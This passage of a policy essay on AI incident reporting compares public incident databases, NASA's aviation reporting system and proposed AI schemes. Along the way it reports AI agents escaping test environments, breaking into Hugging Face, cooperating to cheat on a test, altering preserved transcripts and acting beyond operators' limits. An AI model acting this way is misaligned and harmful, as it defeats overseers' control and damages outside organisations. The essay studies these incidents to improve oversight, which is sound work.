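| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI might have shared preliminary findings with Australia in August |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share the lessons | Other developers could have tested their own controls for the same weaknesses |

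The third recommendation would probably improve the public record most. It would also be hard to carry out, because someone has to decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate and find investigators who understand a company's systems without depending on its goodwill. The data rule would support it, but if agents can alter the preserved transcripts, developers would also need logs that the agents can't access.

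### The case against wider duties

One objection is that engineers who are still trying to contain an incident shouldn't have to spend the day writing to regulators in several jurisdictions. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest a bare notice at first, with a full report once the company has dealt with the problem. They would also let companies report many lesser events periodically. A notice with a date and two sentences would have taken OpenAI very little work, given that it later published a 37-page report.

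Another objection is the Frontier Model Forum's concern about trivial reports. Agents probably attempt small forbidden things all the time in testing, so this is a good argument against reporting every control failure. It is a weaker argument against requiring a report when an agent gets into someone else's systems, which is a fairly clear trigger and hopefully a rare event. Near misses inside a company's own network are harder to write a rule for, and periodic summaries may suit them better than individual reports.

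Lawsuits are the most serious concern. The chronology that makes OpenAI's report useful also shows that staff had warnings and let the tests continue. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, and other companies could reasonably decide to write less in their own reports. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with voluntary disclosure, which brings more scrutiny to companies that volunteer information than to those that don't. That partly supports a mandatory rule, because a developer wouldn't stand out for reporting if every developer had to. A report's contents could still create legal risk, so lawmakers may need to restrict how courts can use them. Such protection would disadvantage victims like Hugging Face, who might need the same facts to claim damages.

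### The entry a public registry could have carried

An official registry could have opened an entry on 16 July and corrected it as the companies learned more, using only facts they had already published.

| Field | 16 July | 21 July | 26 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | An autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face | The agents had escaped from an internal OpenAI test | Hundreds of agents cooperated, mainly to cheat on the test |
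| Developer and model | Unknown | OpenAI; GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | The unreleased model did most of it |
| Harm | Access to some internal datasets and credentials; effect on customers unknown | No change | Four private code repositories copied; accounts on other services misused |
| First known warning | Blank | Blank | May |
| Response | Hugging Face closed the weakness and replaced credentials | OpenAI tightened its controls | OpenAI had shut the unreleased model down |

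This entry contains no obvious trade secrets and nothing that would help anyone repeat the attack. If near misses had been reportable, a registry could have published a shorter entry around the end of June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It might have reported only that agents in an unnamed developer's test had reached the internet without permission.

The AI Incident Database, an unofficial public collection, published such an entry, but no government did. It lists the attack as incident 1604, dates it to 11 July and links 12 reports. Its list of the systems involved includes an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model". OpenAI calls this model "Internal Model 1", while Wijk and colleagues call it "HPIM" ("highly-persistent internal model"). If the model turns up in another incident under a third name, readers will have no official identifier to connect the two incidents.

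## Public databases compiled from news reports and volunteers

The AI Incident Database could publish its entry on the Hugging Face attack because the companies and journalists had already made the facts public. Almost everything in the database comes from such sources. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), recalls starting work on it in late 2018 because AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes and, unlike aviation or nuclear power, had no shared record of failures. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar collection, and AIAAIC is an independent one. Because these databases use public material, they have few sensitive details to remove, but they miss whatever companies keep to themselves.

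### From submission to entry

Anyone can submit a public document, such as a news article, court filing or company statement, to the AI Incident Database. The submitter enters its link, title, author, dates and full text, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system.

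The editor looks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To test the causal link, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. If an ordinary security flaw leaks data that a company was collecting to train a model, the leak is out of scope.

An episode counts as a near harm here only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts its power would count, but a robot detecting the fault and shutting itself down usually wouldn't. In the pharmacy case, the supplier's clerk noticed the cancelled insulin order, so the episode would probably qualify if somebody published it.

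A document that shows a danger but describes no qualifying event is classified as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this category after such submissions had accumulated in the review queue for two years.

Editors give each incident its own number and file every report about that event under it. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, reports of both go under one number. Editors can record a new event involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a "variant" of the earlier incident. The rules are looser for coordinated campaigns. Editors may create one entry for a disinformation operation and another for a particular video within it, so one operation can add two incidents to the total.

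The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the date, the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The systems field lets readers find failures of the same model in different companies' products, which they can't do in the EU's database. But editors mustn't guess which model was involved. In October 2026, agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and interacted with its staff. In its report, Epoch described the agents as publicly available frontier models but didn't name the models because it hadn't verified which they were, so an editor working from that report can't name them either.

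Researchers can add their own classifications. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records the kind of harm and who suffered it. Two people classify each incident independently, and others review their work, according to AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and marks each judgement as known or potential. This distinction is useful because news articles rarely establish a technical cause.

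Manual classification is slow. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents, of which 214 were classified under the CSET scheme and 188 under a second scheme. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models can instead classify the database's reports, using five schemes. The MIT team compared eight models with expert reviewers to see whether the models were consistent enough.

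Anyone can download a snapshot of the whole database, so outsiders can redo an analysis or apply their own definition of an incident. They need to note the snapshot's date because editors keep adding old events and merging duplicate names.

### Hard cases for editors

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials began using the faulty parts of the system, and the harm continued after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. The database treats the scandal as one incident, though an editor could justify a separate entry for each family.

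Repeated failures cause a similar problem. A chatbot with millions of users can give thousands of them the same bad answer, and nobody could write an entry for each. Editors also have to combine incidents when news reports don't give enough detail to tell them apart. For example, one entry covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes.

Harm can also be spread across so many people that no single victim is visible. In one entry, YouTube is alleged to have recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues say the database includes such cases, though they are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare. The 2026 guide seems stricter. Under it, editors treat a statistical pattern as an issue until they can identify the events behind it, so a similar study submitted today might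 not be recorded as an incident.

Finally, some facts are unavailable to everyone. Public sources seldom reveal a model's exact configuration, and even its developer may not know it if a customer changed the system or someone lost the logs. Even with perfect logs, deciding whether AI caused a harm means judging what would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would also leave gaps, and the altered transcripts in the OpenAI case are good evidence for this.

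### Victims' names, disputes and corrections

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe victims by group first and name a person only when the name materially improves the record. If an article identifies an elderly woman who lost money to a voice-cloning scam, the entry should refer to "elderly scam victims". Editors have more reason to name a politician shown in a fake video, or a plaintiff who chose to speak publicly.

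Leaving a victim's name out of an entry offers limited protection, because editors have to preserve the full text of each source and the attached article may still contain the name. Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to identify private victims just because their names are in the data, but they can't enforce that request. If a newspaper later deleted a victim's name from an article, the database could still hold the old version.

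Editors use words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly" for disputed claims. They can state a violation as fact once a court or regulator has found one, but a claim settled without an admission is still described as alleged. If later reporting undermines the evidence that AI was involved, they should revise, reclassify or remove the entry. They may update an entry when new facts emerge, but they shouldn't silently change which events it covers.

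*AI Hacking Incidents*, a smaller public file of cyberattacks, uses a clearer method. It grades the evidence that attackers used AI, and of 289 attacks it rates 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Readers can exclude the doubtful cases from a count, which is much harder when only a word in a title indicates doubt.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor uses software for most of the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The steps are:

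1. Software selects events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If they disagree with the event's label, the most common label among the articles wins.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
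5. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD defines an incident as an event that has caused harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss that the AI Incident Database would list as an incident would therefore probably count as a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

The method is fast and covers many more countries than a few editors could, but some of its classifications are odd. On 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a forecast of job losses in Germany as a hazard, along with Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts. It listed 850 planned job cuts at Qantas as an incident on the grounds that they violated labour rights. That is a stretch, because the entry mentions no law or agreement that the airline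 broke.

The monitor also handles slowly developing stories poorly. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. On 10 November, the monitor labelled Australia's plan for an AI regulator an incident because the plan followed the Medicare breach in June. At the AI Incident Database, an editor would attach that news to the existing entry as a response.

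The OECD says it doesn't independently verify the articles and can't guarantee their accuracy. Each summary is written when the event enters the monitor, so it might not reflect a newspaper's later correction. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

### A common form, and AIAAIC

Submissions to the monitor would follow a standard form. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drew up 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, product recalls portal and AI classification scheme. They kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of these sources or added essential details. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

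Perset and colleagues hope governments will adopt the OECD's form before they build incompatible systems, since changing them later would be expensive. California and New York have already required a form with only four fields, but their agencies could add more from the OECD's list. The OECD's form would make incidents easier to compare across borders, but it wouldn't determine what is published, because sharing would still be subject to each country's laws on privacy, intellectual property and security.

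AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") has a broader scope than the other two, and its records show why a common form would help. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that AIAAIC recorded a system's purpose and technology, which the AI Incident Database then lacked, but had no field for the people affected. Neither collection recorded the severity or cause of an incident, or the version of the AI involved.

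They also question some of AIAAIC's entries. One concerns smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by xAI, an AI company. The smog did not result from anything an AI system did, so counting it as an AI incident would be misleading, though it may still belong in a list of controversies.

When Agarwal and Nene examined AIAAIC, the public could read most fields, but only paying members could see the data on harms. The fee may help fund the work, but it keeps the most important part of a record from non-members for reasons unrelated to its sensitivity. The form Agarwal and Nene propose would keep the submitter's name, email address and any extra information they supplied from the public.

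### Why the counts aren't rates

| Collection | Latest available count | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1828, mid-November 2026 | Harms and near harms |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935, 10 November 2026 | Incidents and hazards in the news |
| AIAAIC | 1,420, September 2024 | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | 289, 17 November 2026 | Reported cyberattacks since 2023 with stated or suspected AI use |

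The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, mostly because the two use different methods and definitions. The OECD page showed about 17,629 entries in mid-September, so the monitor added roughly 23 a day over the next eight weeks. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents in the three months to July, fewer than two a day. Its highest incident number isn't an exact total, since editors can retire duplicate entries.

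These totals alone don't give incident rates, because none comes with a denominator, such as the number of conversations people had with a chatbot or the distance robotaxis drove. The entries also differ greatly in scale. Incident 1824 is a romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, while in incident 1825 a bus in Japan hit a stone wall and nobody was injured.

The totals also depend on where editors look. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that fake election videos in Kosovo led him to search the country's press for older cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. In the previous three months, Atherton had added 109 incidents, many of them older cases he found by searching news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe. The rise from 109 to 148 is therefore weak evidence that AI was becoming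 more dangerous.

Such searches partly correct a bias that affects every collection based on news. Atherton and McGregor expect these collections to have too many entries about wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events, and too few about harms to marginalised groups or routine decisions inside organisations. Reporters are more likely to cover a strange chatbot answer than a benefits office that wrongly rejects applicants.

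The OECD says on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would also fall if incidents stayed just as common but journalists wrote more about new products and stock prices.

The guide by McGregor and Atherton describes the AI Incident Database as a selective archive. This is more cautious and more accurate than McGregor's description of it as "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". The database is good evidence that a kind of failure has happened, but poor evidence of how often it happens.

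### Events that never reach the news

These collections can include a detailed account of a public failure, with several sources and the names of the companies, but not an event that only the AI's developer knows about. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and other companies had found tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. Most caused no known real-world harm, but the total is far larger than the AI Incident Database's entire collection, which covers every kind of AI.

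Near misses are especially likely to be absent, because people seldom write about accidents that were avoided. Even a published near miss might not enter the AI Incident Database, because its editors normally exclude errors that stay inside testing and have no wider consequences. If OpenAI had announced in May that a test agent had reached the internet, the editors might have listed the announcement as an "issue" at most.

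*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a report from CSET, recommends combining this kind of public reporting with mandatory and voluntary reports to an independent body, because each misses too much alone. Public databases can also help readers check official ones. If newspapers described several serious incidents in a year when California's annual summary reported none, readers would have reason to ask why the summary left them out.

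### McGregor's advice to companies and governments

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own data, but after eight years they mostly haven't. He thinks companies hold back mainly because they fear lawsuits. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being labelled harms.

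He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer fairly quickly. But it would add nothing to the shared record he set out to build, since a company could fix its own agent while its competitors kept making the same mistake. It also gives lawyers, whose job is to protect the company, a large say in what engineers write down.

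McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents and label them clearly as such. Officials already know how to share information about software flaws, and companies object less to that than to a government file of harms that could be used against them in court. Governments could then add other kinds of incident. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the full range of terms and begin with voluntary reporting.

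This order makes political sense, but it leaves out a lot at first. A chatbot can encourage a teenager to harm himself, or a hiring tool can discriminate, without any security failure. A temporary starting point can also last for years if the companies that opposed the wider version keep opposing it.

### Open models and agents

Official reporting can also miss incidents involving models that people run on their own computers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a post about New York's law from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the developer of an open-weight model often can't see what users do with it and so can't report what goes wrong. They are more worried by a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 than by the Hugging Face attack. The demonstration showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm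 that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices.

Matias and Zhang want reporting to include everyone in the chain between the model's developer and the business that uses it. They would judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it controls, instead of by training compute. They also call for common standards for reports and investigations, a less burdensome way to file, and rules on conflicts of interest. They argue that investigators' independence matters partly because training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and researchers have no reliable way to prevent this.

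Their strongest argument is about who can see an incident. If the pharmacy's agent ran on an open model on the hospital's own servers, the hospital might be the only party that knew about the stolen password, and neither California nor New York would require it to report the incident. It is less clear how a government could make thousands of small businesses report, or find people to read the reports. A voluntary system would be easier to start, but the hospital would probably want a promise of confidentiality first. Whoever ran the system would then have to decide what to remove before publishing, a problem the news-based databases have largely avoided.

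## Confidential reporting in aviation and its counterparts for AI

A hospital whose AI agent has misused a password is in much the same position as a pilot who has flown somewhere she shouldn't. Neither has hurt anyone, and reporting what happened could prevent an accident but also get them into trouble. American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots and other aviation workers send accounts of unsafe events, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts. Two schemes from 2026 would collect similar reports about AI, and one is explicitly modeled on NASA's system.

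### Why pilots report to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call. The pilots told their company, but it had no system for sharing the warning with other airlines, according to NASA (2021). That December, TWA Flight 514 crashed near Washington in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in May 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots, and it recognised that this "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a paper about the scheme, describes NASA as an independent research organisation with no power to regulate or punish.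 NASA also wanted the data for its research into how people make mistakes when they work with machines and one another (human factors).

The FAA still pays for ASRS and grants the immunity that comes with it, so NASA isn't completely independent of the regulator. Pilots don't seem to mind much, probably because they mainly care whether the FAA can find out who filed a report.

### From filing to publication

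In *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article about AI incident reporting, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who used to work for the United Nations, describes filing one of these reports. A controller had told him to stay out of a block of airspace, but another radio call drowned out the part of the message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". He flew through a corner of the airspace, and nothing happened.

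NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, explains how the agency handles a report like his:

1. The pilot files online or by post. The top part of the form, the identification strip, holds his name and address.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date and time it arrived. Within five working days, two analysts read it, give it a rough category and decide how much more work it needs.
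3. If the report reveals a continuing hazard, NASA can send a de-identified alert to an organisation able to fix it.
4. NASA groups reports about the same event into one record.
5. For the reports they select, analysts code the details in a standard vocabulary. They may phone the pilot to clear up anything vague.
6. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the strip to the pilot as his proof of filing.
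7. After a final check of the coding, the record enters the public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

The strip with the pilot's name stays attached to the report until the analysts have finished, so they can ask the pilot questions. NASA then removes it and no longer has a name that could be leaked or given to a court.

Grouping reports gives analysts more than one view of an event. If Accascina's controller had also filed a report, the analysts could have compared what the controller said with what the pilot heard. NASA (2013) reported that it matched 20% of reports in this way.

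Anyone can search the database or download ready-made sets of 50 records on topics such as crew fatigue and near collisions. Most pilots are more likely to see *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin that NASA has published since 1979. It reprints excerpts from reports, along with their lessons. In 2023 it had more than 33,000 email subscribers.

The alerts go to fewer people but can have quicker results. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA can't order such changes. By the end of 2023, it had sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

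### What NASA removes

According to NASA (2021), de-identification covers people, companies and any other identifying information. In practice, NASA treats the details differently:

| Detail | What NASA does with it |
| --- | --- |
| Reporter's name and address | Returns the strip and deletes its own copy |
| Date and time of filing | Deletes them with the strip |
| Other people and companies | Removes them |
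| Date and time of the event | Publishes the month and a six-hour period |
| Place | Names it where the hazard is local, but may otherwise replace an airport's code with "ZZZ" |
| Aircraft type | Usually publishes it |
| Original report | Destroys it |

NASA can publish the aircraft type without identifying the airline because many airlines fly the same type. One of its recent searches for outsiders collected incidents in which particular warnings appeared on the Boeing 737. The results are useful to every airline that flies the 737, and they don't identify any of them. Publishing the model's name in an AI incident file is harder because the name usually identifies the developer, but it is also the detail other customers most need. The file could still hide the business that was using the model, as ASRS hides the airline.

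### The limits of immunity

Filing a report doesn't stop the FAA from finding that a pilot broke a rule. It may learn about the violation from radar or a controller and record it as a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation in an enforcement action in the previous five years.
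- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA returns a strip from the report form to the person who filed it, as proof of filing. The FAA promises not to use a qualifying report to discipline that person, and NASA won't give the FAA a report for that purpose. The promise covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

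NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the FAA's rules, warns that NASA doesn't de-identify these reports before passing them on. A pilot who has crashed therefore can't stay anonymous by reporting the crash to ASRS, and the scheme doesn't have to weigh her confidentiality against the claims of people she injured.

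### Why two million reports don't give an accident rate

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days of ASRS and 8,841 a month in 2023, bringing the total to almost 2.07 million. This increase does not reflect an equal rise in the danger of flying. Part of it came from airlines that forward reports from their internal schemes, and by October 2013, NASA was connected to 176 schemes at 75 airlines. In 2020, reports fell by 39%, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights.

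Aviation officials know how many flights take place, while public AI databases lack a comparable total. But nobody knows what share of aviation mistakes people report, and that share probably varies by type of mistake. A pilot who strays into controlled airspace may suspect that radar has recorded it, so she has a good reason to file for immunity. She has less reason to report briefly falling asleep on a quiet night flight, because nobody else may ever find out.

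Counting records in the public database is even less reliable, because analysts choose which reports to process fully. NASA records a broad category for every report it receives, but its briefing does not give the share that is fully processed. A jump in records about drones could mean that drones are causing more problems or that analysts are choosing to fully process more of the reports about them.

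Confidential aviation reports are much better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often they do. Since 2007, for example, NASA has used them to study how planes run into the rough air left by other aircraft, including the spacing between the planes, the aircraft types and the consequences. An AI incident file could support the same kind of study, such as one on how agents come across passwords, even if no one knows how often this happens.

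### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of an industry learning from its failures.

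Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of the SAFE guidelines. All five companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which was then a week old and had grown to more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face has experience as a victim, and Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products. But the five lead companies don't include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, all of which have said that their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations that summer. SAFE will need reports from companies like these to gather much information about frontier models.

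Under the draft, an organisation would report a security incident, an agent's misbehaviour or a near miss through a confidential channel. The alliance would analyse the report, notify affected organisations and look for failures that recur across cases. Its reviews would cover the model, its safeguards, and the tools, monitoring, staff and suppliers around it. In the Hugging Face case, such a review would have examined the flawed software on OpenAI's network and the on-call staff's decision to let the test continue.

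SAFE might publish different material from NASA. The Linux Foundation's announcement mentions reusable tests, settings for other companies to copy, advice on responding to incidents, and detection rules, which security software uses to recognise an attack. These could be more immediately useful than a pilot's story, since a company can install a detection rule the same day. But the announcement doesn't promise a public database of de-identified reports. Outsiders might get the defence against a failure without an account of the failure, and couldn't judge whether the defence addresses the real cause.

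The draft allows publication where appropriate. Accascina objects that this doesn't specify whose safety counts, so a company could present its own embarrassment as a danger to the public. He would instead keep reports confidential and publish the lessons by default, with narrow, documented exceptions that are time-limited and open to review. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific risks, but wouldn't alone decide what is safe to publish. California's law also requires companies to explain what they remove from their safety frameworks, but nobody reviews the explanations. Accascina's rule is better on that point, although someone would have to pay the reviewers.

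The Linux Foundation mistakenly describes ASRS as a system for analysing "flight accidents", but NASA sends accident reports elsewhere. SAFE would face a difficulty here because it would accept actual incidents as well as near misses. An incident can have victims with legal claims, and SAFE would leave existing legal duties in place. A developer that reported a break-in to SAFE might therefore also have to report it to a regulator, and could still be sued over it.

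### The federal guidance of October 2026

The voluntary October guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the government's most detailed advice on securing the environments where companies test AI agents. Researchers at the companies told him that hundreds or even thousands of escapes like those at OpenAI and Anthropic may have happened over the summer.

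The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent significantly breaches its operator's limits without being instructed to. A control near miss is an event that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of such an incident, whereas in aviation a near miss usually means a narrowly avoided crash.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system causes the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include an agent making unauthorised payments, moving machinery or contacting outsiders. Hoefer thinks the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to the State Department fit the definition, even though the model didn't break into anything.

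In its press release on the guidance, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance itself also includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that relied on the press release could leave out an escape that stayed inside its own network. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies tell companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents, but list a common scoring method as future work.

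The last three practices call for a company to coordinate with the parties affected by an incident, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer reports that the guidance provides channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Companies should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. For example, a police department that receives an odd tip from an AI model could use this channel to alert the developer before the developer's own monitoring does.

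The agencies also want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. This is compatible with how ASRS handles reports, because NASA destroys only its own copy of a pilot's account, and radar data and cockpit recordings are separate. In an AI scheme, the developer could likewise preserve its logs while the recipient of a report deletes the name of the engineer who submitted it.

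According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, to design a process for reporting them to federal officials. Companies may find it hard to treat reporting as a confidential way to share lessons if the White House is demanding the same facts. Some basic arrangements are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers and users as areas for future work.

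### How an AI company differs from a pilot

ASRS protects pilots partly because each is one of thousands who file reports. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, and a report of a botched 737 landing could have come from any of many crews. There are too few frontier AI developers to provide the same anonymity. If SAFE published an account of a thousand agents cooperating to cheat on a test, most readers in the industry would guess whose agents they were.

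The pilot's main fear is also easier to remove. She fears that the FAA will suspend her licence, and the FAA can promise not to. An AI company fears lawsuits, prosecution, bad publicity and regulators in several jurisdictions, and no single agency can promise to protect it from all of them.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, points out that controllers and military radar operators can see a plane whether or not its pilot reports anything. An AI company may be the only witness to what its agents did, and the public usually finds out when the company chooses to disclose it. Pilots file reports partly because someone else may already know about their mistakes, but a company that is confident nobody else knows has much less to gain from immunity.

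Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That is true, but a common record doesn't give companies a reason to contribute to it.

A better reply is that outsiders sometimes detect AI incidents too. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Flores himself mentions a case at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, where a cloud firewall caught an AI agent escaping from training and staff at first took it for an ordinary security breach. Cloud providers, security firms and the owners of attacked systems are the closest thing AI has to radar, and several such companies helped to draft SAFE. If they reported what they saw, a developer that stayed silent would risk exposure. But they can detect only agents that reach someone else's systems. No outsider could have seen OpenAI's agents trading notes on the company's own network in May and June.

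AI incident reports could come from individuals as well as companies. ASRS takes reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics, and an engineer at an AI company could likewise report a test that should have been stopped. Robusto, in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, proposes a voluntary national hub for reports from developers, researchers, whistleblowers and people harmed by AI. Reporters could give their names only to the hub's staff. The engineer has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator, so Robusto also proposes legal protection against retaliation. A published account could still identify her, so the hub might have to delay publication until it could combine her report with similar ones.

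### What a safe harbour could cover

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for developers. The FAA's four conditions are a useful starting point for designing one and show how narrow a successful safe harbour can be, though they would need some changes to suit a company.

Most escapes by agents would meet the requirement that a violation be inadvertent. A company that saw an alarm and let the test continue should probably not be protected, at least for what the agents did afterwards. Excluding crimes and accidents would leave out cases with serious harm and perhaps some break-ins, so the safe harbour would mostly protect near misses. That may be the right place to begin, because near misses are the incidents least well covered by existing reporting laws and the easiest for a company to keep private.

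The five-year rule would work badly for AI companies, because one finding against a company with thousands of staff and many more AI agents would remove its protection for years, just when regulators most wanted to hear from it. It would be fairer to remove protection only when a company repeats the same failure.

The ten-day limit would also work well for AI, especially because it can run from the day the pilot should have known. That wording would discourage a company from leaving an alert uninvestigated to delay the date of discovery. In the Medicare case, the limit would have ended OpenAI's protection almost three weeks before the company told the Australian government.

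None of this would stop a lawsuit. For that, Congress would have to limit how courts can use a report. One approach is to keep the report out of court but allow the company's logs and emails as evidence. Hugging Face could still prove its losses, and OpenAI's engineers could write a frank account for other developers without giving every plaintiff a ready-made summary. Lawyers would argue about where the report ends and the underlying facts begin, but that seems a smaller problem than having no candid reports.

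A 2015 American cybersecurity law, which protects companies from liability when they share data about cyber threats, offers a precedent for protecting AI reports. However, a stopgap keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protection through 2035. If protection for AI reports also depended on repeated short extensions, companies would have little reason to build their routines around it.

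Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the summer's escapes. He may be right about broad immunity, but the aviation version is easier to defend because the FAA can still find that a pilot broke the rules when it waives the penalty. A regulator could likewise record that a developer had failed to control its agents, require it to fix the cause and waive only the fine.

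*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much less forgiving system. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe to release. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate emergency measures and demand the information it needed to find the cause.

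This works better when a company is the only witness, because officials could examine the evidence themselves once they knew about an incident. They would still depend on the company to tell them about it. The definition could also produce a very large number of reports, because it might cover strange test results that weaken a claim without endangering anyone.

Aviation uses both approaches. Investigators with legal powers handle accidents, while NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports of mistakes that people wouldn't volunteer to an investigator. An AI version could require a report whenever an agent entered someone else's systems and offer a safe harbour for less serious incidents. ASRS can be lenient largely because another agency deals with crashes. AI has no such agency yet, so adopting only the lenient reporting system would be risky.

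### Who should receive the reports

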